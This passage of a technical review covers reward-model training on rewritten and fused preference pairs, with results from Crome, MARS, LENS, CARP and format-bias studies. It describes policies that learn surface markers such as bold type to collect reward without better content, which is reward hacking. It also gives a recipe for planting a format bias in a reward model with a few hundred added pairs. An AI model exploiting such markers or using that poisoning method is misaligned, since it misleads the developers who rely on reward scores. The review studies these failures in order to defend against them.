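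Unrelated prompts also fit better with what people want from formatting. A tie on a question about passports still lets the model prefer the egg list when someone wants to boil an egg, whereas a tie on the original question does not. The ablation doesn't test whether training keeps the two situations separate.

The paraphrase result is limited evidence about format rewriting. Paraphrasing changes the words and may leave the layout alone, whereas turning prose into a table changes the layout and ideally few of the words. The paraphrases were always added alongside upgraded and degraded replies, so their separate effect is unknown. The version without ties also seems to have had fewer pairs, so dataset size could again explain some of the difference. Finally, the experiment used only tie labels, so it offers no guidance to a developer who reformats replies to widen coverage and asks people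 which format they prefer.

### Does the gain survive best-of-N?

How a reward model performs in use matters more than its accuracy on labelled pairs. The Crome paper samples up to 32 replies from Gemma-2-9B-IT to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. The pairwise versions of Crome and RRM each pick one reply per prompt, and GPT-4 judges which pick is better.

| Replies sampled | Crome's pick better | RRM's pick better | Tie | Crome's share without ties |
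|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 66% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 67% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% | 67% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 67% |

Crome wins about twice as often as RRM at every N, so the gain carries over to best-of-N. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that the advantage doesn't grow with more samples. Crome wins more often at 32 than at 4 because there are fewer ties, presumably since two reward models choosing among only four replies will often pick the same one. The results against the model trained on original pairs alone look almost identical.

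In a safety test, however, all three reward models selected harmful replies more often when they had more replies to choose from. The test used harmful requests from WildGuardTest, a public test set, and measured how often the selected reply complied. As the number of samples rose from two to 32, the rate rose from 32.2% to 39.4% for Crome, from 32.8% to 42.1% for the model trained on the original pairs, and from 32.5% to 41.7% for RRM. With 32 samples, Crome's rate was only two to three points lower than the others', despite its large lead in RewardBench's safety category.

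The study uses the reward model for best-of-N selection but doesn't train a policy with it. This is a serious omission because the method is meant to prevent policies from exploiting spurious features.

### MARS: augmenting the pairs that the model finds hard

Crome generates its synthetic pairs first and then discards the easy ones. *MARS* (Margin-Aware Reward-Modeling with Self-Refinement; Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) selects pairs before augmenting them. It concentrates augmentation on pairs with a margin near zero, where the margin is the score gap between the chosen and rejected replies, and repeats the process as the model improves.

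The argument for this rests on the curvature of the training loss, which is its second derivative. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the curvature with respect to the score gap Δ is

σ(Δ) × (1 − σ(Δ))

The curvature is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, about 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the scores noticeably worsens the fit, so the data determine the model's weights more precisely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that augmenting low-margin pairs, those with a small gap between scores, raises the average curvature.

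However, the formula gives the same value whichever reply is labelled "chosen", so a mislabelled close pair constrains the weights as strongly as a correctly labelled one, but toward the wrong values. Since wrong labels are probably most common on close pairs, a strategy that seeks out such pairs will select mislabelled ones along with those that expose the model's real weaknesses. Crome's filter has the same problem. For either method, checking labels by hand is most useful on the pairs that the selection step picks.

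Bhattacharjee and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety, and DeBERTa-v3-base, a reward model far smaller than the others described here. They compared MARS with no augmentation, uniform augmentation of all pairs, and West-of-N's pairs of best and worst replies. Uniform augmentation is the useful comparison because it separates the effect of choosing hard pairs from the effect of augmenting at all. They report that MARS consistently outperformed it.

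Unlike the Crome team, they also used the reward models to train two policies of about a billion parameters each. The differences in head-to-head results between policies are small, ranging from 52:48 to 58:42. Distinguishing a 52:48 split from chance with the usual 95% confidence takes about 2,400 comparisons.

The revised version of *MARS* (2026) adds a second criterion, the distance in meaning between replies, to sharpen the contrast between the chosen and the rejected reply. It reports improvements on RewardBench and on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. If the criterion works as described, format rewriting is poorly suited to this method, because a faithful rewrite means nearly the same thing as its source and a pair made of the two has almost none of the desired contrast.

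### LENS: adding noise instead of text

Writing 150,000 synthetic replies takes a lot of compute. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) propose LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis), which makes new embeddings from existing ones instead of writing new replies. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a prompt and reply, and a small reward model can learn to score these numbers directly.

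First, a small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and expand it again. During training, an extra term pushes the compressed versions of chosen and rejected replies apart. LENS then adds a little random noise to the compressed versions, keeps the most plausible results and expands them into new embeddings. Each new embedding keeps the label of its source, so any version of the chosen reply ranks above any version of the rejected one. Tao and colleagues prove that this ranking holds as long as the noise and the compression error are small compared with the original difference in quality.

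They started with only 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of two datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. For the text baselines, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote new replies instead of rewriting existing ones, and an existing reward model labelled them. To test each reward model, the team had it pick the best of 16 replies and used another reward model, from the Skywork series, to score the pick. Higher scores are better, but the scale is arbitrary.

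| Method | HH-RLHF, original pairs | HH-RLHF, 8 times the data | TL;DR, original pairs | TL;DR, 8 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh replies, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Fresh replies, small model on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS did better than newly generated text when both enlarged the original data by the same factor, even when the text baseline trained the whole 8-billion-parameter model. Generating the data for HH-RLHF took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 with text, which matches the claimed 18-fold speedup. Including training, the whole process took 0.4 hours with LENS and 5.2 with text, a 13-fold speedup. All timings are for a thousand starting pairs on a single processor.

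The lead most likely comes from the noise, which stops a small reward model from memorising a thousand examples by making it give similar scores to everything near a known reply. The size of the dataset can't explain the lead, and neither can new content, because LENS adds none. The amount of noise matters. In a test with four times the data, Tao and colleagues got 1.96 with a variance of 0.01, but only 1.63 with a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 with a variance of 1. The compression step also matters, since adding noise directly to the embeddings had almost no effect.

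Label quality may account for another part of LENS's lead. LENS copies human labels, while the text baselines use machine labels for everything beyond the first thousand pairs. Three further text baselines, which used no outside reward model, show how much label quality can matter. With eight times the data on HH-RLHF, the score was 1.77 when the language model judged its own replies, 1.63 when a reward model labelled data for its own further training, and 1.32 when the label came from the probability the model assigned to each reply. The last score is below the 1.49 from the original pairs alone, so adding data can make a reward model worse.

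Label errors also appear in a medical dataset. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) built preference pairs with a method modelled on RMBoost and had a judge model validate all of them. Pairs that included real user behaviour were 92% accurate and purely synthetic pairs 83%, so the synthetic pairs had about twice the error rate.

The benefit of LENS carried over to a policy, at least with a simple training method. Tao and colleagues used two reward models, one based on LENS and one on synthetic text, to choose the best of 16 replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, then fine-tuned a policy on each set of choices. GPT-4 preferred the LENS policy in 61% of comparisons and the other in 39%. Because the policies were trained on replies that had already been selected, they could not search for replies that fool the reward model.

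These results give a developer with few labelled pairs good reason to try noise before paying for rewrites, if the only aim is to keep the reward model from overfitting. LENS can't widen coverage as format rewriting is meant to, because adding a little noise to the embeddings of a thousand prose paragraphs won't give the reward model an example of a table. People also can't read a noisy embedding, so they can't check it claim by claim, as they can check a rewrite for a missing altitude note.

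### More replies or more prompts?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect a few replies to many prompts or many replies to a few. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* includes one of the few comparisons that hold the total number of replies constant, but it concerns the auxiliary prompt decoder in the paper's method, CARP, and not the reward model.

The decoder reads a representation of a reply and tries to reconstruct the representation of the prompt. A small error means the reply is plainly about what the user asked. The team trained one decoder on 20,000 prompts and another on 80,000, both with one reply per prompt, and a third on 20,000 prompts with four replies each. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote 300 chosen replies to be longer or more sycophantic while keeping the facts. The team tested whether the decoder's error was smaller for the original than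 for the restyled version.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Maths | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one reply each | 73% | 94% | 71% | 79.3% |
| 80,000 prompts, one reply each | 75% | 98% | 77% | 83.3% |
| 20,000 prompts, four replies each | 86% | 93% | 84% | 87.7% |

Four replies per prompt did better overall than four times as many prompts, with 263 correct pairs against 250. Each decoder was measured at its best stage of training. The idea is that replies to the same prompt share what the prompt asked for but differ in style, so the style differences cancel out over many examples. In maths, the extra prompts helped more than the extra replies.

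The comparison also changes both the number of replies per prompt and the range of models that wrote them. The third decoder received several replies to each prompt, and the additional ones came from DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Some of the benefit may come from the wider range of models. If so, the result supports sampling from many models, and four rewrites by a single augmenting model might not produce the same benefit.

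A decoder can resist restyling without being able to judge quality. All three decoders correctly picked the chosen reply over the rejected one about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The team intended this, because the decoder was supposed to supply information that the preference labels don't contain. But it means the 87.7% doesn't directly measure how well a reward model would rank replies after training on four replies per prompt.

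The team then used the decoder to adjust the loss on 70,000 ordinary preference pairs, without adding new ones. The reward model learns more from a pair when the decoder scores the chosen reply as closer to the prompt, and less when it doesn't. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by the number of pairs in each part, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. RRM, which does add data, reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher, at 75.5% against 74.5%.

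The clearest effect was on length bias. The team lengthened helpfulness replies and then shortened the results, much as RATE rewrites replies twice. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher in only 24.6% of cases. The adjusted model did so in 48.0%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference. When each model picked the best of eight replies to AlpacaEval prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 was 41.0% with either model, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9% with the adjusted one. A reward model can evidently lose most of a bias in a controlled test while its choices in ordinary use improve only slightly.

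### The comparisons nobody has made

The missing experiment for format rewriting is a simple comparison between a reward model trained on pairs with reformatted replies and one trained on the same number of freshly sampled pairs, with the same base model and equally reliable labels. Crome's use of paraphrases comes closest, but it doesn't change the layout of replies or control for the amount of training data.

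There is no comparable evidence for fusion, so nobody has compared it with format rewriting for reward-model training or tested whether the two together do more than either alone. Khairi and colleagues found that fused replies make good answers and good examples for fine-tuning, but a reward model needs contrasts between better and worse replies, which a good example may not provide. No study has compared the labelling rules by training reward models on the same set of rewrites or fused replies with inherited labels, ties and fresh judgements in turn.

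Tests against human opinion are scarce as well. GPT-4 or another reward model judged many of the results above, and a reward model trained on synthetic pairs may learn to agree more with such judges without agreeing more with people. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) takes a better approach by testing on human judgements. It adds 11,346 synthetic training pairs, made by improving and degrading tutors' replies, to 2,979 existing ones. For the test, annotators compared 337 pairs, with an agreement of 0.93 on the 57 they shared, and the researchers inferred another 77 on the basis that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

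The other large gap is in policy training. Crome and CARP go no further than best-of-N selection, and LENS fine-tunes a policy on selected replies. Only the MARS experiments use the augmented reward models to align policies, and those policies have about a billion parameters. None of these results shows what happens when a large policy trains for thousands of updates against a reward model trained on rewritten or fused replies.

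## How do the augmenting model's biases get into the reward model?

A reward model trained on rewritten or fused replies can learn the augmenting model's habits along with whatever the developer wanted to teach it. This can happen in several ways:

- Traces of the augmenting model appear more often in chosen replies than in rejected ones, so they predict the label.
- The augmenting model gives every reply its favourite layout, length or opinions.
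- Fusion drops answers that only a few of the source replies gave.
- A judge model related to the augmenting model prefers the new replies and labels them as better.

A marker is any trait of wording or layout that reveals that the augmenting model wrote a reply, such as frequently putting key terms in bold. A marker does little damage when it is unrelated to the labels, but the damage grows as the relationship strengthens, at a rate that can be calculated from the Bradley–Terry loss.

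### How a marker earns a score

Suppose the reward model's score is a content score plus a bonus β for replies with the marker. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so β drops out if both replies have the marker or neither does. Only discordant pairs, in which exactly one reply has the marker, affect β.

Suppose also that the two replies in each discordant pair are equal in content. The gap between the marked reply and the unmarked one is then β. If q is the share of discordant pairs in which the marked reply is the chosen one, the average loss is

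−q ln σ(β) − (1 − q) ln σ(−β)

The slope of this loss with respect to β is σ(β) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(β) = q, which gives

β = ln(q / (1 − q))

| Share of discordant pairs with the marked reply chosen (q) | Bonus for the marker (β) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | No finite value |

At q = 1, the loss keeps falling as β grows, so the bonus rises for as long as training continues. The formula doesn't include the number of discordant pairs, so a hundred pairs with q = 0.9 have the same best fit as a hundred thousand, although a single pass through only a hundred may not be enough for the reward model to reach it.

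The labelling rule largely determines q. Take the earlier pool of four original replies, a rewrite of each and one fused reply, and a marker that the rewrites and the fused reply share. The pool contains 20 discordant pairs:

- Twelve pairs match an original with the rewrite of a different reply. With inherited labels, the marked reply wins six of them, because if A beat B, then A also beats B′ and A′ beats B.
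- Four pairs match an original with its own rewrite. With tie labels, each counts as half a win for the marked reply.
- Four pairs match the fused reply with an original. If the developer always puts the fused reply first, the marked reply wins all four.

So q is (6 + 2 + 4) / 20 = 0.6, and β is 0.41, or somewhat more if the original replies differ a lot in content. For a trait that only the fused reply has, such as a phrase about combining perspectives, all eight of the fused reply's pairs are discordant, and q rises to 1 if the fused reply always wins. q is also 1 for the marker in rewrites if a developer rewrites only the chosen replies and pairs them with untouched rejected ones.

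### When marked replies really are better

Fusion is supposed to improve replies, so a high q may reflect better content. Suppose the fused reply in every discordant pair has better content, worth 1.5 points to readers, who therefore choose it 82% of the time. If the reward model scores the improvement at the full 1.5 points, it learns no bonus for the marker. If it scores the improvement at only 0.9 points, it learns a bonus of 0.6, and if it misses the improvement entirely, the bonus is 1.5.

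All three reward models predict the same labels and have the same loss, so the training data can't distinguish between them. A bold heading is probably easier to detect than correct advice about fridges, so a reward model is more likely to learn the marker. Separating the two explanations requires discordant pairs, in which the fused reply is no better than its source, or worse, and is labeled accordingly. A developer who always labels the fused reply as the winner mislabels these pairs.

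A bonus that is right on average can be wrong for a particular reply. Suppose the reward model scores the content of the bad fusion about bread 1 point below that of the short but correct reply A, and gives every fused reply a bonus of 1.5. The bad fusion then scores half a point higher overall, and the reward model predicts that 62% of readers would prefer it.

Policy training makes this worse. In the candidate pool, the headings and phrasing came with better content because the augmenting model supplied both. A policy can learn to produce the headings and phrasing without the better content and still receive the bonus.

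### Formats in ordinary preference data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced format bias from preference data to reward models and then to policies. They first counted formats in the chosen and rejected replies of four datasets. The table shows the figures as chosen/rejected.

| Dataset | Who chose | Replies with bold | Replies with lists | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
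| RLHFlow, a mixture of public datasets | Mixed | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% | 167 / 140 |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 198 / 175 |

These percentages give only a minimum for q, because both replies in a pair may contain bold type. If no AlpacaEval pair had bold type in both replies, q would be 42.8 / (42.8 + 16.8), or 0.72. Any such pairs would raise q, so the corresponding bonus is at least 0.94. For people's choices on Chatbot Arena, q is at least 0.63 and the bonus at least 0.52.

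Those bonuses are valid only if nothing else differs, which is unlikely here. The AlpacaEval data come from 258 models, each compared with GPT-4. Stronger models may write better replies and also use more bold type, so the counts can't show whether bold type itself wins votes.

To test whether models prefer certain formats, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of replies per format, with each pair differing only in that format. They collected replies to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven open models, picked those that used the format, and removed it to make the second version. A model with no preference would pick the formatted version about half the time. The table gives the formatted version's win rate in percent for GPT-4 as a judge and for three reward models, counting ties as half a win.

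| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

(The paper's detailed results imply 71% rather than 75.8% for GPT-4 and lists. For Zephyr, another model in the test, they give 82% for lists where the summary gives 50%.)

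All three reward models favour bold, but they disagree about most other formats. FsfairX shows how a small imbalance in the data can produce a strong preference. It was trained on the RLHFlow mixture, where 0.49% of chosen replies and 0.61% of rejected ones contained emojis. If no pair had emojis on both sides, q would be 0.45 and the penalty for emojis only 0.22 points. Yet FsfairX preferred the version without emojis in 85% of the test pairs.

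These results are compatible because the win rate measures how consistently a model favours a format, not how strongly. A penalty of 0.22 hardly matters when one reply is clearly better, but even a tiny penalty decides the winner when two replies are otherwise identical. A faithful rewrite differs from the original reply in little besides format, so small format biases matter most for the pairs that format rewriting creates.

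### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues then planted biases in a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point and deleted all samples with bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen reply used one of these formats and the rejected reply was the same text without it. They trained Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on the 200 pairs described above.

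| Added pairs as a share of the base data | Bold win rate after adding bold pairs | List win rate after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

With 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs together, the win rates were 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

A share of 0.70% is very few pairs. It would be about 500 of the 71,600 pairs the paper reports for the base. If that total was counted before the deletion, the number is probably closer to 200, since a later experiment in the same paper lost 57% of its pairs when the team deleted the same formats.

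The derivation suggests that so few pairs are enough because the deletion leaves no discordant pairs for bold or lists in the base. Every discordant pair then comes from the added data, so q is 1. If the base had instead contained 5,000 discordant list pairs, with the list chosen in half of them, adding 500 list-preferring pairs would raise q to only 3,000 / 5,500, or 0.55, and the bonus to 0.18.

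The stripped base is a realistic starting point for an augmenting model. If no reply in the older data contains that model's particular markers, no older pair can offset the new ones, so the first few hundred synthetic pairs alone determine the bonus for those markers.

The experiment is less informative about common formats such as lists, because developers don't normally delete them. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the UltraFeedback pairs without deleting anything. Its win rates were 89% for bold and 92.5% for lists, higher than those of any model with planted pairs, so ordinary labels from GPT-4 created a stronger bias than the deliberate attack did.

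The bold win rate of 57.5% without any bold examples is also hard to interpret. It is 115 of 200 pairs, barely outside the range expected by chance. If the preference is real, it may come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the language model that became the reward model, since it uses a lot of bold type.

### From the score to the policy

The team next used the biased reward models to choose replies or to train the model that writes them. Choosing replies by best-of-N had a moderate effect. Llama 3 8B Instruct used bold in 42.8% of its replies and lists in 57.1%. When the reward model with both planted biases picked the best of up to 256 replies, those shares rose to 51.9% and 64.4%. All four reward models in this test raised the shares, including the one trained on the stripped data.

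Policy training had a much larger effect. The team started from an earlier Llama 3 8B model that almost never used bold, and trained it in three ways on about 60,000 prompts with the same reward model. In one-round DPO, the starting policy writes all the replies, and the reward model picks the best and worst of five for each prompt. In three-round DPO, the policy writes new replies after every 20,000 prompts. The third method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps updating the policy from the scores of its new replies.

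| Policy | Replies with bold | Replies with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

In one-round DPO, the reward model can only choose among replies from the starting policy, which contain hardly any bold type. With several rounds, the policy uses more bold each time it writes new replies, so there is more bold for the reward model to reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content. The maths scores fit this explanation, as they changed by less than 4 points in either direction while bold use rose about seventyfold under three-round DPO.

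The AlpacaEval win rates rose a lot, but GPT-4 is the judge, and it picked the bold version in most of the matched pairs. The correction adjusts for length but not bold type, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the same bias.

The results don't show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs, because the paper reports no three-round or PPO run with the stripped reward model. Its comparison with two published policies suggests caution about attributing the increase to those pairs. One policy, which started from the same model and learned by repeated DPO from a reward model without planted pairs, used bold in 41.5% of its replies. The other, trained with PPO, used it in 7.9%.

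### When every reply has the same habits

A developer could try to avoid an imbalance by having the augmenting model rewrite every candidate reply. The marker would then appear on both sides of every pair, leaving no discordant pairs to create a bonus for it or to rule one out. The reward model's score for the marker would depend on any preference its underlying language model already had. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on scores from the stripped reward model, its use of bold and lists still increased.

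Some habits change a reply in ways that reward models already favour or penalise. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for such preferences. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems and then rewrite correct solutions at two to three times the length, which raised the average from 171 to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one of ordinary length. The last column gives the results after the team applied a correction to the finished reward models.

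| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, couldn't distinguish correct from wrong solutions at ordinary length, but it scored long solutions higher. The four newer models scored them lower, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove the older bias. The rewriting may also have introduced errors, which would justify part of the drop in scores. An augmenting model's wordiness can therefore raise or lower the scores of its replies, depending on the reward model.

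All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of a correct answer reduced how often the models preferred it to a wrong answer without the phrase, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. If a format rewrite changes "about 40" to 40, a reward model will probably score it higher even though it is less accurate. A developer who uses existing reward models to label or filter rewrites could reinforce this mistake.

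The correction in the table works on the numbers inside the reward model. The team averages the model's internal representation of replies with a trait, subtracts the average for replies without it, and gets a direction p that stands for the trait. If h is the representation of a new reply and p has length 1, the corrected version is

h − (p · h) p

This removes the part of h that lies along p before the model computes its score. With a direction for expressions of doubt, each reward model's average penalty shrank from between 9 and 31 points to less than 4 points, whether positive or negative. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, was 70.1% before correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the doubt correction. The correction needs examples with and without the trait, so a developer has to know which trait to look for.

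### Opinions and other traits in generated text

An augmenting model can also change the values a reply expresses. If its outputs lean towards secular, self-expressive values, as those of the models in the values survey described earlier did, its rewrites and fusions could move replies towards those values wherever wording or emphasis can vary. If the developer then labels the augmented replies as better, those values become markers of a better reply, like any other trait the model adds.

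In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours such as a preference for Italian food in small policies, in one case by rewriting replies in an existing DPO dataset. They passed these behaviours on to models of another family through generated transcripts. They used different base models for teacher and student to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from a teacher's text that has no obvious connection to those traits.

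These experiments show that preference data and generated text can carry traits into policies, but they don't measure whether a reward model trained on such text gives the trait a higher score. A policy learns to produce the text, whereas a reward model learns only what separates chosen from rejected replies. If a trait appears equally in both, a policy fine-tuned on the replies could still learn it, but the labels would not train a reward model to favor it.

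### What fusion leaves out

Fusion changes which answers appear in the candidate pool. In the earlier example of a user struggling with a loss, suppose that one in five sampled replies offers religious comfort. A developer fuses five replies using the consensus method described above, keeping only what at least three of them share. If the replies are independent, the religious passage appears in only 5.8% of fused replies, compared with 20% of the originals.

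That loss alone would leave the reward model with fewer examples, but the labels can also add a penalty. Suppose the developer pairs each fused reply with each of its five sources and always labels the fused reply as better. For every 1,000 prompts, about 819 pairs have the religious passage only in the rejected source, and about 109 have it only in the chosen fused reply. So q is 109 / 928, or 0.12, and the formula gives a bonus of −2.0. The reward model would learn a large penalty for religious comfort even though nobody had expressed a dislike of it.

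The same calculation gives a bonus of 2.0 to an answer that appears in 80% of the sources. This bonus is useful when the majority is right about a fact, but harmful when the replies differ because users want different things.

For this setup, 2.0 is an upper estimate, because the reward model could instead learn to predict some of the fused replies' wins from their layout or wording. Free fusion may also preserve the minority answer more often, since a model told to combine the best parts of the replies might keep the religious passage or mention both kinds of comfort. The developer can check this without training a reward model, by counting how often answers that appear in only one or two sources survive fusion.

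### Reward models that prefer a particular model's style

If reward models can learn markers of the models that wrote their training data, trained reward models should show signs of it. Fein and colleagues looked for such signs in 4,800 replies from 24 models. For each reply, they took its average log-probability per byte under one of ten open language models and subtracted the median for the other nine. The difference is high when the reply is much more predictable for that model than for most of the others. They then measured how closely this difference tracked the reward model's score.

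The correlations were weak on average, with a mean size between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models, or about 1% of the variation in how the replies rank. Some individual correlations were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to replies typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest of which corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

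Replies that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may just be better, which is the harder case from the derivation. The comparison with the other nine models controls for how predictable a reply is in general, but not for its quality. However, replies typical of Llama-2-7B, an older model, scored lower with Skywork-Llama 8B (−0.21) and higher with DeBERTa (0.16), so quality alone can't explain both reward models' scores.

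Sharing a base model doesn't explain the pattern well either. Fein and colleagues cite *RewardBench 2*, which found that reward models rank replies from models with the same base slightly higher on average. But in their own results, the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B over that of Llama 3.1 8B. The preference may come from the training data instead. Text from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families is common in public preference datasets, although the study didn't trace any correlation to particular data.

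The correction that worked for length and doubt has no reported equivalent for style. Fein and colleagues conclude that a simple linear correction can't work for style because style is entangled with content. As evidence, they trained a classifier to recognise style from each reward model's internal numbers, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The first classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. The second scored about 0.54 for four of the five reward models and 0.62 for the other.

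One direction carried most of the style information that the classifier could find, so the conclusion seems too strong. Removing that direction might still damage the scoring of content or leave the correlation intact, and only a direct test on rewards would show whether it does either. It is safer for a developer with an augmenting model to assume that style bias will be harder to remove from a finished reward model than length bias.

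### When the judge is related to the augmenting model

Labels can be wrong because of how the developer made or paired the replies, but a judge model can also create the imbalance by preferring text from models related to it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Preference Leakage* using student models, which are trained on another model's replies.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

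The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when the judge is related to it. Suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when student B's teacher is. Its win rate with its own teacher is then 20% above its average of 50%. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

| Teachers that also served as judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
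|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score is large only when Gemini is one of the teachers. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's. The effect is strong in four of six comparisons, which is too often for a developer to ignore but not enough to assume that every judge favours models related to it.

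The effect was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the student's teacher. With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when the judges came from older series. Adding a generation of training made less difference. When a second student was trained on the first student's replies, the original judges still favoured it, with a score of 19.3% on the same prompts and 22.3% on different ones, so a preference can carry over through another model's text.

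The score also depended on the kind of data. It was 5.2% when the teachers only labelled pairs of replies for DPO and didn't write them. The larger figure is more relevant to an augmenting model, because such a model writes the text that the judge compares.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their students. When asked whether a reply came from a related student, they were right 30% to 53% of the time. But after training on examples, BERT, a much smaller language model, identified which of three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. So the replies contained markers that a trained model could detect, even though the judges couldn't identify them. A reward model is also trained and reads whole replies, and its training would favour detecting those markers whenever they predict the label.

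Rewriting replies gives some evidence about what the markers are. In a further test that replaced Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B neutralise one kind of surface feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the style or the format, and hardly at all without the wording. Style and format seem to account for much of the preference, but a substantial part survived every rewrite, so a reply's origin can still affect a judge after the reply has been reformatted.

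Self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text, is the simpler case. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judge models can recognise and prefer their own replies, but their own evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 ranked itself one place higher on AlpacaEval than human voters did on a public leaderboard, and it ranked three versions of Vicuna, which Li and colleagues treat as its students, 1.33 places higher on average. That comparison involves only four models, and the two leaderboards use different prompts.

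Neither the leakage tests nor this ranking comparison involved training a reward model, so the derivation gives only a rough idea of what would happen if the effect carried over to one. In an evenly matched contest, a leakage score of 23.6% corresponds to a related judge picking its student about 62% of the time. If a judge favoured fused replies by that margin over source replies that people like just as much, q would be 0.62 and the marker would earn a bonus of about 0.5. That bonus is enough to decide a close pair and to reward the augmenting model's style thousands of times during policy training.

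## Which checks and countermeasures work, and what do they cost?

A developer can search the preference pairs for markers before training the reward model, then test the trained model for the bonuses it has learned. Both checks take little compute compared with writing the synthetic replies. Countermeasures take more compute, and most published ones lower the reward model's accuracy elsewhere.

### Searching the preference pairs

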